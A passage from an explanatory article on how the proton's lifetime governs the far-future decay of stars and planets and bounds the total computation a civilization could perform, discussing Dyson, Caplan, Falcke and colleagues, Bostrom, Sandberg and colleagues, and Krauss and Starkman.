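A neutron star of the same mass radiates the same power from a much smaller surface, so it is warmer, about 3 K. As it loses mass, its outer layers are no longer dense enough to keep neutrons from turning into protons and electrons, and its crust of ordinary matter thickens inward. After 2.7 proton lifetimes, the star has shrunk to about 0.09 solar masses, too little for a neutron-star core to survive. Adams and Laughlin describe it then becoming something like a white dwarf, but later work on neutron stars at this minimum mass suggests that they explode.

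Planets are simpler because they are not dense enough for fusion to rebuild their nuclei. An iron planet becomes mostly hydrogen after six half-lives, or 4.2τ. The formula above gives an Earth-mass planet a power of about a milliwatt if τ is 10³⁷ years, and about half a watt if τ is 2.4×10³⁴ years. Adams and Laughlin, who round more coarsely, give 0.4 mW for the longer lifetime.

Black holes remain after protons have decayed. Those of stellar mass evaporate by Hawking radiation in roughly 10⁶⁵ years, and one with the mass of a galaxy lasts about 10⁹⁸ years. Apart from black holes, the universe then contains dark matter, photons, neutrinos, and thinly spread electrons and positrons.

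### How the limit moves the dates

Every date for the destruction of matter scales with the proton's lifetime, τ. The table compares the lifetime that Adams and Laughlin assume with the shortest lifetime allowed if all protons decay into a positron and a neutral pion.

| Event | Time in proton lifetimes | If τ = 2.4×10³⁴ years | If τ = 10³⁷ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all protons have decayed | 0.69 | 1.7×10³⁴ | 6.9×10³⁶ |
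| Neutron star reaches its minimum mass | 2.7 | 6.5×10³⁴ | 2.7×10³⁷ |
| Iron planet is mostly hydrogen | 4.2 | 1.0×10³⁵ | 4.2×10³⁷ |
| White dwarf is as light as Jupiter | 6.9 | 1.7×10³⁵ | 6.9×10³⁷ |
| White dwarf becomes transparent | 21 | 5×10³⁵ | 2.1×10³⁸ |
| White dwarf's last proton decays | 130 | 3×10³⁶ | 1.3×10³⁹ |

The lifetime of 2.4×10³⁴ years gives the earliest dates for this decay mode. If protons instead decayed invisibly with a lifetime of 10³⁰ years, a white dwarf would be gone by about 2×10³¹ years, and it would be colder until then because most of the energy would escape. Even so, the order of events would not change, because galaxies scatter their stars ten billion times earlier.

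The lower limit on the proton's lifetime does not set a latest date for the decay of stars and planets. If protons can disappear only in pairs, Adams and Laughlin's formula gives a lifetime of about 10¹⁰¹ years for a boson mass of 10¹⁶ GeV. Dead stars would then outlast the black holes. Such a star would continue to decay even after it had turned to hydrogen, whose nuclei are single protons. Cold hydrogen forms molecules, and the two protons in a molecule fuse after about 10⁶⁰ years, which puts them close enough together to decay.

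### If protons do not decay

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked what would happen to cold matter over unlimited time if protons were stable. Atoms in a solid are held in place by their neighbours, but quantum mechanics occasionally lets an atom tunnel through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. Over about 10⁶⁵ years, this tunnelling makes even the hardest rock flow like a liquid, and the rock's own gravity pulls it into a sphere.

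Nuclei can tunnel too, eventually turning into iron, whose nuclei are among the most tightly bound. Caplan (2020), in *Black Dwarf Supernova in the Far Future*, gives Dyson's estimate of the time this takes as T = e^S T₀. T₀ is a characteristic nuclear time, somewhat under 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and S ≈ 30 A^(1/2) Z^(5/6), where A and Z are the mass number and charge of the nucleus that forms. When two silicon nuclei merge into nickel-56, which then decays to iron, A = 56 and Z = 28, so S is about 3,600 and T is about 10¹⁵³⁰ years, usually rounded to 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

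Dyson's formula ignores density, which strongly affects fusion in a frozen star. Caplan includes it and finds that the heaviest white dwarfs, by then cold "black dwarfs", eventually explode. Electrons can support such a star up to a mass of 1.44 (2Y_e)² solar masses, where Y_e is the number of electrons per proton or neutron. In carbon, oxygen or silicon, Y_e is 0.5. When nickel-56 decays to iron, it emits positrons that annihilate electrons, and Y_e falls to 0.464. This lowers the maximum mass by 14%, to about 1.2 solar masses, and a star above the new maximum collapses.

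This would happen to black dwarfs of roughly 1.16 to 1.35 solar masses, about 1% of all stars. The Sun will leave a remnant of about half its present mass, which is too light. The heaviest would collapse first, after about 10¹¹⁰⁰ years, because they need only a little iron at the centre to do so. The lightest must turn to iron all the way to the surface, which takes up to 10³²⁰⁰⁰ years, though Caplan doubts that the fusion formula holds at such low densities. Fred Adams told National Geographic (2020) that the physics seemed "legit" as long as protons do not decay.

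Caplan's supernovae seem to require some protection for baryon number that the Standard Model does not contain. The model's own weak-force processes can remove protons and neutrons three at a time, and Adams and Laughlin crudely estimate that this would take 10¹⁴¹ years. Selection rules would slow the process further, but the estimate would have to be too low by more than 900 orders of magnitude for black dwarfs to survive until the first explosion.

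### The claim that gravity makes dead stars evaporate

Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, propose a much earlier end. In the popular picture of Hawking radiation, pairs of virtual particles appear near a black hole's horizon, and one of each pair falls in while the other escapes. The three physicists had argued in *Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation* (2023) that no horizon is needed, because curved spacetime can separate the pairs by itself, much as a strong electric field separates oppositely charged particles. White dwarfs and neutron stars also curve spacetime, so they should radiate away their mass too.

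They calculate that the lifetime depends mainly on density, as ρ^(−3/2). A neutron star lasts about 10⁶⁸ years, and a white dwarf of 1.3 solar masses about 3×10⁷⁸. That white dwarf is unusually dense. By the same rule, one with a more ordinary density of a million grams per cubic centimetre would last nearly 10⁸¹ years, and the Moon would last 3×10⁸⁹. The effect would destroy the black dwarfs long before they could explode if protons are otherwise stable, but it is irrelevant if protons decay in anything like 10³⁷ years.

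Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, checked the underlying formula against cases with known exact answers. A purely magnetic field creates no particles, but the formula gives a negative rate, which implies a probability greater than one that the vacuum stays empty. A uniformly expanding universe should create no photons, but the formula gives a nonzero result. They also point out that the term responsible for the radiation does not depend on the quantum state of the field around an object. In standard theory, the field around a compact object without a horizon, such as a dead star, can be in a state in which nothing radiates.

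Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke answered in their *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023) that the critics had mistaken the formula for the lowest-order term of a series, and that negative rates do not arise if one requires probabilities to be non-negative. They also restricted the formula to stationary situations. Ferreiro and colleagues countered with de Sitter space, an empty universe that expands at a constant rate. It counts as stationary, and the formula gives a negative rate there too. A separate critique, *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime in a New Approach* (2023), also concerns this case. In their paper on stellar remnants, Falcke and colleagues concede that the approximation fails for magnetic fields, but maintain that it works for static electric fields and around black holes.

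Another difficulty is that energy conservation requires the radiated energy to come from the star's mass, and a cold star can lose nearly all its mass only if its protons and neutrons disappear. Each pair of particles carries away far less energy than a proton contains. Falcke and colleagues suggest that many small losses might add up until a proton turns into a positron and a pion, but leave open whether an isolated proton could decay this way. The mathematical physicist John Baez objected in the blog post *Dead Stars Don't Radiate* (2025) that quantum field theory in curved spacetime would then be consistent only if baryon number could change, which he called "utterly shocking".

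The result is less shocking than claimed, since many theorists already expect quantum gravity to violate baryon number. But the calculation treats the star as a smooth lump of matter and the radiation as a massless field, and it includes no process that can turn quarks into leptons. Because that process is missing and the formula is disputed, 10⁷⁸ years is a conjecture about how long white dwarfs could last, not an established upper limit.

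## How the proton lifetime enters estimates of future computation

Published estimates of the computation possible in the future range from about 10⁸⁵ to about 10¹²⁰ operations. Much of the difference comes from different assumptions about how long computing continues. The proton's lifetime can affect an estimate in which computing continues for 10³³ years or more, but not one in which it ends when the stars burn out.

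### Estimates that run on starlight

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, compared the loss from using the cosmic endowment late with the loss from never using it, and measured the loss from delay in lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star powered a computer doing 10⁴² operations per second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷ of those operations, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then mean 10³⁸ fewer hundred-year lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer lives per second. If the supercluster held only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives per second.

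These numbers seem to call for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite lesson for anyone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives. Human choices might delay colonization by years or decades, while extinction would forfeit everything. Since galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. (People who care only about those already alive have more reason to want speed.)

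Proton decay could change the result of this comparison only if it made the usable future much shorter than a billion years. Even the weakest limit from modern searches, about 10³⁰ years for decay into invisible particles, rules this out because it is 21 orders of magnitude longer than a billion years. A longer usable future would strengthen Bostrom's conclusion, because more would be lost through extinction.

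In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that the endowment could support at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, he put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. A star like the Sun emits 3.8×10²⁶ W. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules (the Landauer limit), so the star's power is enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Multiplying by 10²⁰ stars and a typical stellar lifetime of 10¹⁸ seconds gives 10⁸⁵. An emulation that needs 10¹⁸ operations per second uses roughly 10²⁷ in a century, so 10⁸⁵ operations would support 10⁵⁸ lives of that length.

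A span of 10¹⁸ seconds is 32 billion years, about 24 orders of magnitude shorter than the measured limit on p→e⁺π⁰. If the proton's lifetime equalled that limit, about one proton in 10²⁴ would decay while the stars shone. The figure of 10⁸⁵ therefore does not depend on the proton's lifetime. It is a lower bound partly because starlight carries away only about 0.2% of a Sun-like star's mass-energy in that time. Larger estimates assume that someone uses the rest of that energy.

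### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that alien civilizations might be invisible because they are dormant, saving their energy for a colder era. Reversible computing can avoid most erasures, but correcting errors and clearing memory still require some, and the energy needed for each is proportional to temperature. As the universe expands, the background radiation that fills space will cool from 2.7 K today to the de Sitter temperature, 2.67×10⁻³⁰ K, in about 1.4 trillion years, and go no lower. A joule would then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today.

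Protons will easily survive a wait of a trillion years. Their lifetime matters afterwards, because computers give off heat, and a civilization that spends its energy quickly warms itself far above the background. Suppose it spends an energy E evenly over a time t, so that its power is P = E/t, and radiates the heat from a sphere of radius r. If the background is negligible, its temperature is

T = (P / 4πσr²)^(1/4)

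where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates. The number of erasures is N = E/(kT ln 2). Putting the temperature into this gives

N = E^(3/4) × (4πσr²t)^(1/4) / (k ln 2)

Total computation grows only as the fourth root of the time available, so a civilization needs sixteen times as long to compute twice as much.

Sandberg and colleagues worked out three cases for a civilization with a radius of 50 megaparsecs (163 million light years) that turns about 2×10⁴⁵ kg of ordinary matter into energy. The last duration in the table follows from their figures for energy and power.

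| Temperature | Power | Duration | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6×10⁻⁶ K | 5.7×10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁸⁰ as printed, 2.5×10⁹⁰ by the formula |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 5.7×10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ W | About 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

The printed total for the first case is too low by ten orders of magnitude. The energy is 1.8×10⁶² joules, and an erasure at 7.6×10⁻⁶ K takes 7.3×10⁻²⁹ joules, so the total should be 2.5×10⁹⁰ erasures. Sandberg and colleagues print 10⁸⁰ in both the preprint and the copy in Oxford University's repository. Their other two totals agree with the formula, so this looks like a slip for 10⁹⁰.

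They consider 10⁻⁸ K the more realistic target. Below that temperature, quantum tunnelling causes more errors in stored bits than heat does, so further cooling doesn't make memory more reliable. The coldest case is hard to take literally because the heat from a single erasure would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away, and thermal radiation at that temperature has a wavelength hundreds of times the radius of the supercluster, too long for the black-body formula to apply.

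In the first case proton decay sets the deadline, at an assumed 10³³ years. The number of erasures grows as the fourth root of this time, so extending the deadline to 2.4×10³⁴ years, the measured lower limit for p→e⁺π⁰, multiplies the erasures by 2.2. The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the X boson's mass. If the deadline is proportional to that lifetime, the total number of erasures is therefore proportional to the mass. This last relation is an inference from the two formulas, not a claim that Sandberg and colleagues make.

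A large uncertainty in the proton's lifetime therefore produces a much smaller uncertainty in the total computation. The total changes by a factor of about 5,600 between a lifetime of 10³⁰ years and the 10⁴⁵ years estimated for decay through virtual black holes.

Whether there is a deadline affects the number of possible erasures much more than its exact date does. If the civilization must finish within 2.4×10³⁴ years, its own waste heat keeps it at about 3.4×10⁻⁶ K. Waiting then allows about 800,000 times as many erasures as using the same energy at today's background temperature. To reach the claimed factor of 10³⁰, a civilization would have to use its energy so slowly that it hardly warms itself, over a period far longer than a proton can last under most theories.

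### Stored matter heats itself

If a civilization uses its matter more slowly, some of it will decay first, and decaying matter gives off heat whether or not anyone is using it. At a mean lifetime of 2.4×10³⁴ years, 2×10⁴⁵ kg of matter releases 2.4×10²⁰ W. If neutrinos carry off a third of that, the remainder would keep a 50-megaparsec system at about 3×10⁻⁶ K, roughly 300 times too warm for the 10⁻⁸ K case. Sandberg and colleagues leave internal heat sources out of their temperature formula, so this calculation adds a constraint to theirs.

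Dicus, Letaw and colleagues calculated in *Effects of Proton Decay on the Cosmological Future* that the same heating would keep dead stars at a few kelvin if the proton's lifetime were about 10³⁰ years. The supercluster figure is less certain because it comes from treating the whole system as one black body. Matter stored in compact lumps far from the computers could radiate much of its heat into space without warming them.

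By the same calculation, a system at 10⁻⁸ K needs protons that last at least 2×10⁴⁴ years, and its computing would take about 6×10⁴⁴ years. Both times are longer than 2.4×10⁴² years, the longest proton lifetime that Dorsner and Fileviez Pérez found possible with an X boson of 10¹⁶ GeV. The proton lifetime of 10⁴⁵ years estimated for decay through virtual black holes would be just enough. If protons decay sooner, the civilization must store its energy in some other form.

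In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Sandberg discussed *Grand Futures*, his unfinished book on what physics allows a civilization to achieve. He suggested that once the stars have burned out, a civilization could get energy by dropping matter towards rapidly spinning black holes. Friction heats the matter, which can radiate up to about 40% of its mass-energy before it falls in. He expected this to continue until protons decay, at more than 10³⁶ years. No experiment has established that date, which is about 40 times the measured lower limit for the decay p→e⁺π⁰. His earlier post *What kinds of grand futures are there?* put the end beyond 10³² years. In the fourth-root model, using 10³⁶ years instead of 10³² changes the number of erasures by a factor of ten.

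This kind of power plant needs ordinary matter as fuel, so it cannot keep running once protons have decayed. The rotation of a black hole might provide energy after that. Rotation can account for up to 29% of a black hole's mass-energy, and proton decay does not use it up. Sandberg described a way to extract this energy by using mirrors to send waves repeatedly past a spinning black hole, which amplifies them if they pass in the right way. A black hole with ten times the Sun's mass would last about 10⁷⁰ years and barely warm its surroundings, since it emits only about 10⁻³⁰ W.

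Dark matter is another possible fuel, though no one knows what it is or whether it can annihilate. It makes up about 85% of the mass that Sandberg and colleagues list for a supercluster. If a civilization could make it annihilate, the available energy would rise about 140-fold and the number of possible erasures about 40-fold for the same deadline. This gain is much larger than the factor of 2.2 from moving the deadline to the measured limit.

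Neither fuel can replace hardware lost to proton decay. Memory, mirrors and radiators consist of atoms, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that dark matter cannot form structures that process information. A civilization with energy stored in black holes would still need something to compute with after its protons had decayed.

### The case against waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilization has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. They say that erasure uses up negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The Landauer limit gives the energy needed for erasure only when a computer dumps its entropy into a heat bath at temperature T, and Sandberg and colleagues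 assume that this bath must be the background radiation.

Suppose a civilization has two large objects at different temperatures. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the cooler object, until the two temperatures are equal. This process doesn't depend on the background radiation, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for the radiation to cool. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, which Hanson's post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* compares to savings that carry no "penalty for early withdrawal".

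Waiting does pay after a civilization has used up these differences and everything it controls is at one temperature, T_R. Only the contrast with the background is then left. For matter with a constant heat capacity C, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of erasures is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where T is the background temperature. If the background is a tenth as warm as the matter, the expression in the second pair of brackets is 6.7. If it is a millionth as warm, the expression is nearly a million. Exploiting the contrast bit by bit as the background cools gains almost nothing, because halving the size of each temperature step doubles the number of steps but quarters the yield of each.

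Even at this stage, a civilization could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a second object. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no incentive to wait before it has controlled and exhausted all the matter it can reach. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarized his argument fairly, but this does not mean he accepted the objection.

The objection is persuasive about when computing should start, and it makes the proton's lifetime less important because much of the work could be finished long before protons decay. But a cold background is still an advantage in the last phase. Bennett and colleagues' model of that phase does not limit how fast heat can escape, although they acknowledge that real heat exchange would become very slow. Once heat has to leave through a surface of limited size, the fourth-root law applies again.

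They also point out that errors could make extra time worthless. A computer produces less entropy per operation when it runs slowly, but a slow operation leaves more time for errors, and correcting them produces entropy. If errors occur at a constant rate, there is a speed that minimizes the total entropy produced per operation. A civilization short of negentropy would compute at that speed until its negentropy ran out, and proton decay would matter only if it happened before then.

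### Other limits on the total

The expansion of the universe limits how much matter a civilization can collect. According to Sandberg's post, remote galaxies will be out of reach after about 100 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3×10⁵² kg of matter of all kinds, about 70,000 times the 3.3×10⁴⁷ kg in one supercluster. If each region radiates its own heat, the number of erasures rises by the same factor. A civilization's early expansion would therefore affect the number of erasures more than a change in the proton's lifetime from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ years.

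Even if protons are stable, computation is limited because the energy supply is finite and each erasure requires a minimum amount of energy, set by the de Sitter temperature. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman used this to derive a maximum of about 1.35×10¹²⁰ operations. Reaching it would mean using 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules, the mass-energy of about 4×10⁵⁰ kg, at the de Sitter temperature. The calculation does not include the proton's lifetime, which affects only how close a civilization could come to the maximum.

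All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If its density grows with time, the expansion could tear apart galaxies, stars and atoms. Some physicists have argued that this "Big Rip" might come in about 21 billion years. Sandberg said in 2023 that few cosmologists thought this was the most likely outcome.

In 2025 the collaboration behind DESI, a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported that when its data are combined with other observations, weakening dark energy fits them better than constant dark energy. The statistical significance was 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova data included, which is short of the usual standard for a discovery. Luu, Qiu and Tye, in *The Lifespan of Our Universe* (2025), fitted a model with a negative cosmological constant to such data. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding and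 collapses about 20 billion years from now. Other models without a collapse also fit the data.

If the universe ended in a collapse 20 billion years from now, Bostrom's estimate of 10⁸⁵ operations would hardly change, since the collapse would remove only about a third of the 32 billion years of starlight. It would rule out the estimates that rely on a colder universe, because a collapsing universe heats up. Dark energy could therefore make the proton's lifetime irrelevant to future computation.

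| Estimate | Time assumed | Dependence on the proton's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003: one percentage point of risk outweighs a 10-million-year delay | Billions of years | None |
| Bostrom, 2014: at least 10⁸⁵ operations | 3×10¹⁰ years | None |
| Sandberg and colleagues, 7.6×10⁻⁶ K: about 10⁹⁰ erasures | 10³³ years | Grows as the fourth root |
| Sandberg and colleagues, 10⁻⁸ K: 10⁹³ erasures | 6×10⁴⁴ years | Needs protons that last more than 10⁴⁴ years, or another energy store and other hardware |
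| Sandberg and colleagues, about 10⁻³⁰ K: 10¹¹⁵ erasures | About 10¹³⁰ years | Needs matter that is practically permanent |
| Krauss and Starkman: at most about 10¹²⁰ operations | No limit | None in the bound itself |
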